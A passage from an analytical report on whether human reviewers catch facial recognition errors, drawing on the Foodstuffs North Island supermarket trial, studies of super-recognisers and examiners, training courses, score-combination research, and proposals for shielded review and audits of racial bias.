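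The second reviewer may also know the first one's answer. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers' false acceptance rate was 8.3 percentage points higher when they were told that another person had answered "same" rather than "different". If two reviewers accept false matches equally often overall, ρ equals the difference between how often the second accepts them after the first has accepted and after the first has rejected. Knowing the first answer would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.08 by itself. In the second version of Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, the corresponding figure was about 0.22.

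If p is 20%, those correlations would raise joint false acceptances from 4% to about 5% and 8% respectively. The shared difficulty of the faces had a larger effect in the invented example. But the volunteers were following labels from people they had never met. A junior officer who has just watched a sergeant confirm a match may find it much harder to disagree, as Michael Wieners's deference to his colleagues in the Mayfield case suggests.

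Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would remove this influence, but it would not make a close lookalike easier to reject or give two similar reviewers different experience.

### Pairing reviewers of different races

Two reviewers with the same bias can leave far fewer errors but distribute them less equally between groups. In the invented example, the system produces 10 false matches in group A and 50 in group B, and each reviewer accepts 10% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B. The mixed pair in the table combines one of these reviewers with someone who has the opposite pattern, accepting 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

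| Reviewers | False matches left in A | False matches left in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two with the same bias, ρ = 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| Two with the same bias, ρ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 6 | about 11 |
| Mixed pair, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

A second independent reviewer with the same bias multiplies the inequality by the same factor as the first. One reviewer doubles the software's ratio from five to ten, and two raise it to twenty. Two reviewers are still better than one because they reduce the number of false matches left in group B from ten to two. The mixed pair leaves only one false match in group B and keeps the ratio at the software's five.

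The mixed pair has an advantage only if its second member is better at comparing faces from group B. That is uncertain because the evidence for an other-race effect in side-by-side comparison is weak. Even if the effect is real, pairing a white reviewer with a Black one may not help when the suspect is Asian.

Laux and Ruschemeier include greater diversity within teams among common ways of reducing bias. They take this from work on implicit bias in American courtrooms and do not test whether it improves face comparison. The courtroom aim of countering stereotypes is also somewhat different from the aim of telling two faces apart, and a colleague from another background may help with one and not the other.

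Requiring one white and one minority reviewer for every match also creates a staffing problem. If 15% of a force's officers belong to ethnic minorities, that 15% must do half of all the reviewing. Some of them will be poor at matching faces, as some white officers are. A force could instead measure how well its staff match faces from several groups and pair people who make different mistakes, whatever their race. It would need each reviewer's results on individual pairs of faces, because average scores don't show whether two reviewers make the same mistakes.

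### Two staff for every supermarket alert

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, trialled live facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The system compared the face of everyone who entered a store against that store's watchlist of people whom staff had linked to violence or other seriously harmful behaviour. If it found a match, two trained staff members were supposed to verify it before anyone approached the customer.

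The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, or 69%, according to figures from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, which ran an inquiry alongside the trial. Staff approached people after about half of the alerts. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) reports that the company's evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, found nine people whom staff had approached by mistake, including two they asked to leave.

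Nine mistakes is about one in every 194 of the 1,742 alerts, but roughly one in every 97 approaches. Dividing by alerts includes those that staff ignored, which cannot lead to a wrongful approach. O'Shea (2024) made this objection in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, written for the consumer group Consumer NZ, and proposed dividing by the number of approaches instead. At the time, Foodstuffs had acknowledged only five cases.

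The trial had no independent record of who each shopper was, so the share of false matches that staff caught can only be estimated. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, and nine more false matches got through, then staff stopped about 98% of them. That would be better than the 96% expected of two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of false matches. But some of the 534 may have been true matches that staff wrongly rejected or never resolved. Some of the confirmed matches may also have been wrong without anyone finding out, because staff did not approach everyone they confirmed.

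### What went wrong with the checks

Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to a failure in the human process, but where staff acted on a false alert, the software had made the first mistake and the checks failed to correct it.

In many of these cases, the two-person check may not have taken place at all. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's guest post for a civil liberties group, quotes the Commissioner's inquiry report. The report estimated that in up to 13 cases, staff either approached someone without two authorised people verifying the match or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. The quoted passage does not give separate figures for the two. A skipped check needs a different remedy from a check in which both people confuse two faces, and only the second kind of error is evidence of how well two reviewers work.

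Sagen argues that the true number of failures could be as high as 117. The other 104 are cases with unclear store records. In 70 of them, the notes did not show whether the person was a match or whether staff approached them. In another 31, staff approached someone but did not record whether the match was right, and three more had similar gaps. Sagen is right that poor records make the official count uncertain, but a missing note is weak evidence that a particular person was misidentified. The 31 approaches without a recorded result are the most worrying, since any of them could have been a mistake like the known ones.

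The inquiry report criticised the company for not checking the watchlist for low-quality images before the trial began, and named this as one of four factors in a serious misidentification. A second opinion adds less when both people are comparing the customer with the same blurred photograph.

Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial after false matches harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). The regulator described the setting as the "likelihood of the images matching", but the results suggest that shoppers and staff should not read it that way. If every alert had at least a 90% chance of being right, staff should have been able to confirm about nine in ten, but they confirmed fewer than seven. Staff who take a score of 92.5 for near certainty have less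 reason to check the match carefully.

### The shopper in Rotorua

Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, was shopping at a supermarket in Rotorua in April 2024 when staff told her the store had banned her for shoplifting. Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024) gives her account. She said the staff were looking at a picture of another Māori woman, wearing a cap, on a phone. O'Shea reports that Solomon showed identification and the store still made her leave.

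Conchie (2024) reports in *Supermarket facial recognition trial* that the store called the incident a "genuine case of human error", and that Solomon said she felt "racially discriminated" against. Both descriptions could be accurate. Staff may have confused two Māori women because they found their faces hard to tell apart, because they trusted the alert, or because they were more willing to believe that a Māori shopper was a thief. Solomon's account does not show which explanation is right, but it suggests that staff gave too little weight to new evidence, because they did not change their minds when they had her identification in front of them.

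Solomon took a discrimination case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal. She was still pursuing it in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024). The tribunal does not appear to have published a decision.

The trial cannot show whether Māori shoppers were more likely to suffer such a mistake. Foodstuffs told Consumer NZ that it had not collected ethnicity data, for privacy reasons. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data and AI ethics, accepted that asking wrongly accused shoppers about their ethnicity could cause offence, but thought staff could have noted what was obvious from looking. Even if staff had recorded ethnicity in all of the nine cases, there would have been too few for a firm conclusion. To check whether staff rejected false matches of Māori shoppers less often than those of other people, Foodstuffs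 would also have needed ethnicity data for the 534 alerts that staff did not confirm.

The company has said that the software's developers used data from Polynesian and Indigenous Australian people, among others, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. But in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the Commissioner, Michael Webster, noted that developers had not trained the technology on New Zealand's population. He could not be completely confident about its effects on Māori and Pacific people, so he wanted people to check its results. He also told the company to monitor how skin tone affected both the accuracy of identification and the stores' responses, which would cover the staff as well as the software.

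### Compliance and its critics

Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial had complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scanning every visitor was highly intrusive, but he found that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The system deleted almost all images within a minute, stores did not share watchlists, and staff could not add children to them. He also relied on the two-person check as a safeguard.

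Sagen rejects that conclusion. The Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate before using it, and she thinks poor photographs and missing records show that Foodstuffs did not. She also questions whether the regulator was independent of the project, since his office had recommended the trial and advised on it. The inquiry report itself records a point in her favour, the evaluator's view that the technology most likely made false approaches more common simply because staff were approaching more people.

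Scarlatti nevertheless judged the harm worth accepting. It estimated that the system had prevented about 100 serious incidents, including assaults and abuse. That benefit might justify using facial recognition even if the second reviewer contributed nothing. Webster's finding of legal compliance does not show whether the second reviewer helped either, because it was about the safeguards as a whole. The trial never compared stores using two reviewers with stores using one.

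Foodstuffs North Island still uses the technology and the two-person rule. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets the threshold at 93% and requires two trained staff to confirm that the images are "reasonably identical" before anyone responds to an alert. Two people must now also check each new watchlist entry, including the quality of its photograph. Training covers conscious and unconscious bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not mention. However, the company does not expressly require the two staff to decide separately, so the second may already know that the first called the face a match.

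## Choosing, training and shielding reviewers

Foodstuffs North Island's bias training might make its staff less prejudiced, but it will not help someone who cannot tell two Māori women apart, or who accepts a match because the screen displays one. Employers can reduce poor perception by choosing better reviewers or training them, and can reduce contextual and automation bias by controlling what reviewers see and when. Prejudice is harder to reduce because reviewers have to look at the face. Employers can mostly only look for its effects by checking whether a reviewer accepts more false matches for one group than another.

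### How much better the best reviewers are

In 2018 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes ran its yearly proficiency test for people who compare faces in casework. The test had 20 difficult pairs of photographs, seven of which showed different people. Sixteen facial examiners answered alone and 19 laboratories answered as teams, using their usual tools and taking up to two months. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares their performance with that of super-recognisers, neural networks and novices, who included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

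| Group | Accuracy (AUC; guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 19 laboratory teams | 97.4% |
| 16 facial examiners | 91.0% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 10 neural networks | 87.6% |
| 106 novices | 76.2% |

The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and networks were not statistically significant, but all three groups clearly beat the novices. Examiners took 8.7 hours on average, or about 26 minutes a pair, while super-recognisers took 1.1 hours. British police run over 25,000 searches a month, so comparing one candidate per search at the examiners' pace would occupy roughly 70 full-time staff. According to *Selecting police super-recognisers*, super-recognisers were far more accurate than examiners when both could study the faces for only two seconds, which is closer to the conditions an officer faces when answering a live alert.

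Super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person", and nearly a third of their errors were confident false matches, whereas examiners made none. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale. Working for the police doesn't seem to correct the leaning towards "same person", since it was stronger in police super-recognisers than in those from the general public.

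*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* nevertheless recommends super-recognisers for reviewing database searches, on the grounds that further investigation can often eliminate their false matches quickly. The arrests of Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps suggest that this is optimistic. The paper's fuller proposal is safer. Super-recognisers would screen the candidates and pass likely matches to examiners, who would compare them independently.

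### Whether skill carries over to other races

A police force that hires reviewers for their skill with white faces may give white suspects most of the benefit. Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln found that examiners lost their advantage over untrained people when the faces were of another race. Super-recognisers seem to keep more of theirs. Robertson, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Super-Recognisers show an advantage for other race face identification*, tested 35 white super-recognisers and 360 white people of ordinary ability:

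| Faces | Super-recognisers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 97% | 91% |
| Egyptian | 94% | 86% |

Super-recognisers scored three percentage points lower on Egyptian faces than on white faces, and the comparison group scored five points lower. The gap between those two drops could easily be chance. The researchers tested no Egyptian participants, so the Egyptian pairs may have been harder for everyone. Two of the super-recognisers did worse on Egyptian faces than the average person in the comparison group.

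*The Limits of Super Recognition*, by Bate, Bennetts and colleagues, compared eight white British police super-recognisers with white participants and with Asian participants who had grown up among Chinese faces. The super-recognisers averaged 92% on a memory test with white faces and 86% on one with Chinese faces. On the Chinese faces, all eight beat the white participants' average, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but none did significantly better than the Asian participants. The researchers concluded that police gain nothing by using a white super-recogniser instead of an ordinary person from the suspect's own ethnic group.

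That conclusion is too strong, because the super-recognisers' scores fell roughly within the top half of the Asian group. The test also had only a 54–60% chance of detecting even a very large advantage in any one person. But the result suggests a force could improve its reviews of Asian faces by recruiting Asian reviewers of good ability, without having to find exceptional white ones.

A force should test all its reviewers on faces from every group they will review. Among Robertson and colleagues' ordinary participants, scores on white and Egyptian faces correlated at 0.46, so scores on one test accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on the other.

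### What training courses achieve

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues examined the contents of eleven courses for police, passport and border staff. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two mentioned research on how often people get such comparisons wrong. The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside others who received unrelated or ineffective training.

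| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half a day | 204 Australian government staff | None on three tests |
| Three days | 32 UK police officers and staff | Small gains on two tests; none on images like those in casework |

After three days of training, the police trainees scored 72% on the casework images, while untrained students scored 71%. After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A course that raises confidence but not accuracy could do harm by making reviewers less willing to answer "not sure".

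Narrower training sometimes works. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, a five-and-a-half-minute lesson helped novices compare fingerprints, mostly by reducing false matches. A similar lesson did not improve face comparison. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* reports that people identified masked faces better after learning which features best reveal identity. Simply telling people which feature to look at, such as the eyebrows, did not reliably help.

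There is little sign that training narrows racial differences in face recognition. In *Training Participants to Focus on Critical Facial Features*, Wittwer, Tredoux and colleagues (2019) taught 30 white participants to concentrate on the lower halves of Black faces, which were supposed to be more useful for telling them apart. Eye-tracking showed that participants did so, but their bias did not shrink. In *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias*, people spent five 45-minute sessions learning to recognise individual Black or Chinese faces, which lowered their scores on a measure of implicit prejudice. The result is promising for a bias with few remedies, but lower scores on such a measure do not necessarily mean fewer false matches.

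Training may still be useful. Examiners may have started with more natural ability, but they also receive long mentoring and feedback on their decisions, which short courses cannot reproduce. White and colleagues told the parliamentary inquiry that the benefits of training were small compared with those of selecting people already good at the task. The Home Office was therefore relying on one of the weaker remedies when it cited police training as protection against the racial bias in its software.

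### A shielded review, step by step

A skilled reviewer can still be swayed by a criminal record or a high score. Forensic scientists have developed ways of withholding such information until it can do less damage. Applied to a police face search, they would give a procedure like this:

1. A case manager, who does not compare the faces, removes names, addresses and criminal records from the file.
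2. The reviewer studies the probe image alone and writes down which features are clear and which are too blurred to use.
3. The screen shows the candidates in random order, without scores.
4. The reviewer records a judgement of each candidate and how certain it is.
5. The screen reveals the scores. The reviewer may change a judgement but must give a reason, and a log keeps both versions.
6. A second reviewer repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's answer.
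7. The investigating officer receives the judgements and only then considers the criminal record and other evidence.

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment supports hiding criminal records from reviewers, although it did not measure how many errors this prevents. The record is still used in the case, but only once. The case manager should leave the date of each photograph in the file, because a reviewer needs to know how much a face may have aged.

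The second step comes from *linear sequential unmasking*, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed for forensic laboratories in 2015. The examiner analyses the trace from the crime before seeing anything from the suspect, then receives further information in a fixed order, with limits on revising the original analysis. This guards against the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. It should do the same for blurred faces, but that is an inference from other forensic work, and the experiments on face reviewers described here did not test it.

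Hiding the system's answer has better support, because volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study accepted more false matches when pairs were labelled "same" than when they had no label. Dror's fingerprint study supports shuffling the candidate list, since examiners made more false identifications near the top. People may still favour the top of a shuffled list, but the software's closest lookalike won't always be there. Shuffling also slows the review, because the reviewer can no longer start with the likeliest candidate, and a police force may not accept that delay for a list of 243 faces.

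### What happens when the answer appears afterwards

*Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) tested having reviewers record a judgement before seeing the system's. The participants were 28 professionals, most of them facial examiners, and 28 novices. For each of 40 face pairs, they made a judgement, rated their confidence, saw an answer of "same" or "different" and then decided again. The answer was wrong for half of the pairs.

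| Participants | Accuracy with right answers | Accuracy with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95% | 72% |
| Novices | 88% | 68% |

Recording a judgement first did not stop the system from misleading professionals. When the system was wrong, their advantage over novices was no longer statistically significant. They wrongly changed their answers on about 9% of the pairs showing different people and 15% of those showing the same person. Ng did not test a group that saw the system's answer from the start, so people might have deferred even more if they had not recorded a judgement first.

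The log may therefore be the most useful part of this step. If a reviewer writes "probably different", sees a score of 93% and changes the answer to "same", the investigating officer and a defence lawyer can both see that the final answer depends on the software and does not independently confirm the match.

### Blind verification and known-innocent faces

*Blind verification* means hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. If a force asks for a second opinion only on accepted matches, every second reviewer knows that the first one said yes, so the case manager has to mix in some rejected candidates. Howard and colleagues found that volunteers were swayed by another person's supposed answer, but they did not test whether blind verification prevents this in a working unit.

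Case managers can also insert faces of people who could not have committed the crime, much as police do with the fillers in a line-up. In an ordinary search, nobody knows for certain when a reviewer is wrong, but picking a known-innocent face is always a mistake. If 1,000 lists each contain one candidate from the software and five known-innocent faces, and reviewers pick a known-innocent face 50 times, that is an average of ten picks for each of the five positions. If the software's candidates were also all innocent, and no more convincing than the inserted faces, reviewers would pick about ten of them too.

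The true figure would probably be higher, because the software chose a close lookalike as its candidate. To correct for this, the force could use the same software to pick the known-innocent faces from a large collection. Researchers routinely use faces of known identity in experiments, but the idea of using them to measure errors in everyday police searches comes from line-ups and forensic laboratories.

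### Combining scores instead of approving an answer

A shielded reviewer still has to decide what to do after learning that the system disagrees. A formula can instead combine the two judgements, so that neither influences the other. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this with existing data from 73 people, including 27 facial examiners and 32 students. Each person had judged 84 pairs of faces on a scale from 1 (sure they were the same person) to 5 (sure they were different people).

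A neural network had measured how different the two faces in each pair were. The researchers converted its measurement, s, to the human scale:

converted score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s_min and s_max are the network's lowest and highest measurements, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. Suppose the network's measurements run from 0.2 to 1.0 and the human ratings from 1 to 5. A measurement of 0.4 becomes 2 on the human scale, which leans towards "same person". If the reviewer gave the pair a 4, the average is 3, in the middle of the scale. The average gives the reviewer's objection the same weight as the network's measurement, whereas a reviewer asked to approve the network's answer might have dropped the objection.

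The network alone had an AUC of 0.947. Combining it with each person in turn raised the average to 0.962, but 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the network alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874.

These failures followed what Phillips and colleagues call the *proximal accuracy rule*, which says that combining two judgements helps only if the two judges are about equally good. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between a person and the network grew, with a correlation of −0.90. People could have an AUC as low as 0.855, which was 0.092 below the network's, and still improve its results. When the researchers combined the network only with people within that limit, and otherwise used the network alone, the average AUC rose to 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947.

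They repeated the analysis with another 184 people, 20 harder pairs and a network from 2017.

| | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Network combined with everyone (average) | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Network combined only with people inside the limit (average) | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Lowest human score that still helped | 0.855 | 0.770 |

On the 20 pairs, adding everyone's judgements made the average result worse than using the network alone. An organisation that required a human judgement in every case, whoever made it, would have lost accuracy.

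### Why a weaker judge can help or harm

Signal detection theory explains why there is a limit. If two judges' ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the sensitivity of the average is

combined d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2

The combined d′ exceeds the better judge's only if the other judge's d′ is at least 41% as high. Below that, the weaker judge adds more noise than information. For the two networks in the table, the formula predicts that people would need an AUC of about 0.75 or 0.76 to help. The actual minimum was close to this on the 20 pairs, at 0.770, but much higher on the 84 pairs, perhaps because people and the network made some of the same mistakes.

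The networks date from 2015 and 2017, and reviewers must be more accurate to improve on newer, better software. If a current system had an AUC of 0.999, a reviewer would need to score about 0.90, by the formula, to improve its results. Facial examiners reached 0.91 in the European proficiency test, while novices scored 0.76 and would have made such a system less accurate. The exact limit would depend on how hard the images were. Phillips and colleagues also chose their limits using the same answers they used to measure the improvement, so the gains may be somewhat smaller with new faces.

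Combining scores works best when people and software make different mistakes. In the European test, the different-person pairs that people judged most alike tended to be the ones that networks scored as least alike. That would be very promising for human review, but the test had only seven different-person pairs. Its designers also chose difficult pairs, and they would probably have left out any that fooled neither people nor software. Selecting pairs this way can make people and software appear to disagree.

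In police searches, the false matches are close lookalikes because the software has already ranked candidates by similarity. Its scores may then do little to separate the right person from the wrong ones, and averaging them with a good reviewer's ratings could hide that reviewer's doubts. Phillips and colleagues tested pairs that researchers had chosen, not candidate lists, and did not report results by race. A police force therefore could not assume that the gain would apply to its own searches or to every racial group.

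Another option is to use people only where the system is uncertain. Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop* describes research by David White and others, which found that human judgement improved accuracy for scores between a lower and an upper limit. In the most recent test, only 2–2.5% of checks fell in that range. Reviewing only those checks would save a passport office a great deal of work, but it would be a poor rule before an arrest, because the most convincing false matches would score above the upper limit and no one would look at them.

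### Whether a weak reviewer should stay

If reviewers add little accuracy, one response is to remove them and let the system decide. Another is to stop using the system, because the safeguard meant to justify it does not work.

The best-known argument against relying on human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people generally cannot do what such policies ask of them, so the policies give false assurance and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. The policies also let officials blame the reviewer instead of answering for the decision to buy the system. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. This would effectively ban any use that fails the test.

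Some British police forces cited human operators as a reason to accept racially biased software, but nobody had tested whether those operators corrected the bias.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) disputes a commentator's claim that simple rules for confirming matches could "largely wash out the risk of discriminatory impacts". It argues that the evidence suggests otherwise, because software tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. It recommends image standards, trained staff, audits and published error figures, with warrants or bans only for the riskiest uses. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use, while Montana and Utah require a warrant.

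Defenders of review can reply that comparing faces is only part of the job. Someone also has to discover that the candidate was 300 miles away, take responsibility for an arrest and answer the person who says it was a mistake. Averaging two scores cannot do any of this. Phillips and colleagues also think that keeping a person involved benefits society.

These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but not to let a poor judge of faces overrule or confirm a match. A force could take weak reviewers off the comparison and still require an officer to check alibis, sign the decision and explain it. The person arrested would need access to the records to challenge the decision. Maryland requires the authorities to tell defence lawyers when police used facial recognition, and those lawyers could examine each judgement if reviewers logged it.

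Reviewers who are available to check the context may not do so. New York police have a special unit to review matches, and their rules treat a match only as a lead. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description of the suspect. The argument for human review therefore depends on what officers do in practice, which can also be measured.

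### An audit that could decide a given case

White and colleagues complained in 2021 that tests of live facial recognition had not reported how accurate the human operators were. They also showed that the false positive rate depends heavily on the denominator. The Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.1% for its trials, as a share of everyone who passed the cameras, while independent researchers reported 80%, as a share of the people the software had flagged. Neither figure measures whether human reviewers improve the results.

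To test its reviewers, the force could recruit volunteers from several racial groups who have no photograph in its database, and submit realistic images of them as if they were suspects. Every candidate the software returned would then be a false match of the kind reviewers face in real cases. The force would also need true matches, such as two custody photographs of someone whose identity had been confirmed by fingerprints. The case manager would mix both kinds of match into the reviewers' ordinary work without telling them, and stop each test before anyone acted on the result.

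If reviewers accept 10% of false matches in group A and 20% in group B, the audit would need about 200 false matches from each group, ideally each with a different pair of faces, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in every hundred British searches were such a test, police nationally could collect these 400 in about two months, but a single force would need much longer. Test cases should stay rare where real false matches are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals miss fake identity documents when few are fake, so an audit full of false matches could make reviewers look more alert than they are.

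To compare reviewers' results across groups, the force needs two kinds of sample. A random sample of the software's false matches shows how much risk each group faces, including any risk from closer lookalikes. To find out whether the reviewers themselves are biased, the force also needs pairs that are equally difficult across groups, as in Jeckeln and colleagues' test. It should also record each reviewer's race, or it could mistake an other-race effect for a problem with one group's photographs.

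The audit must then compare the reviewers with the system alone, and the comparison has to be fair. Reviewers always leave fewer false matches than a system whose every answer stands, because they can only reject. They also reject some true matches, and a stricter threshold could do the same. The right comparison is therefore with a threshold that keeps as many true matches as the reviewers do. In this invented result, the software has reported 200 true and 200 false matches in each group:

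| | True matches kept in each group | False matches left in A | False matches left in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold, no review | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Present threshold with review | 160 | 20 | 40 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 160 | 10 | 15 |

In the last row, software alone at the stricter threshold keeps as many true matches as review does and leaves fewer false ones in both groups. The reviewers would be worth keeping if the stricter threshold had instead left 30 false matches in group A and 70 in group B. To estimate the harm to each group, the force would multiply the share of false matches left by the number of false matches the system actually produces in that group.

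The force could randomly assign half of the test cases to a shielded review and half to its usual one, and also calculate what the decisions would have been using a combined score. This would test the steps borrowed from other forensic work on the people who would have to use them.

Such an audit depends on good records. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without tracking false alerts or how employees responded to them. Regulators later banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years. A force that keeps proper records could act on the audit's results. If reviewers beat the stricter threshold in every group, the force should keep them. If they beat it only for group A, it should change who reviews matches in group B, or how. If they beat it for neither, it can keep an officer to check the other evidence and take responsibility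 for the decision, but it should stop telling the public that visual review protects them from false matches. If no threshold, reviewer or combination of the two reduces errors in group B to a level the force is prepared to defend, it should stop using the system for that purpose.
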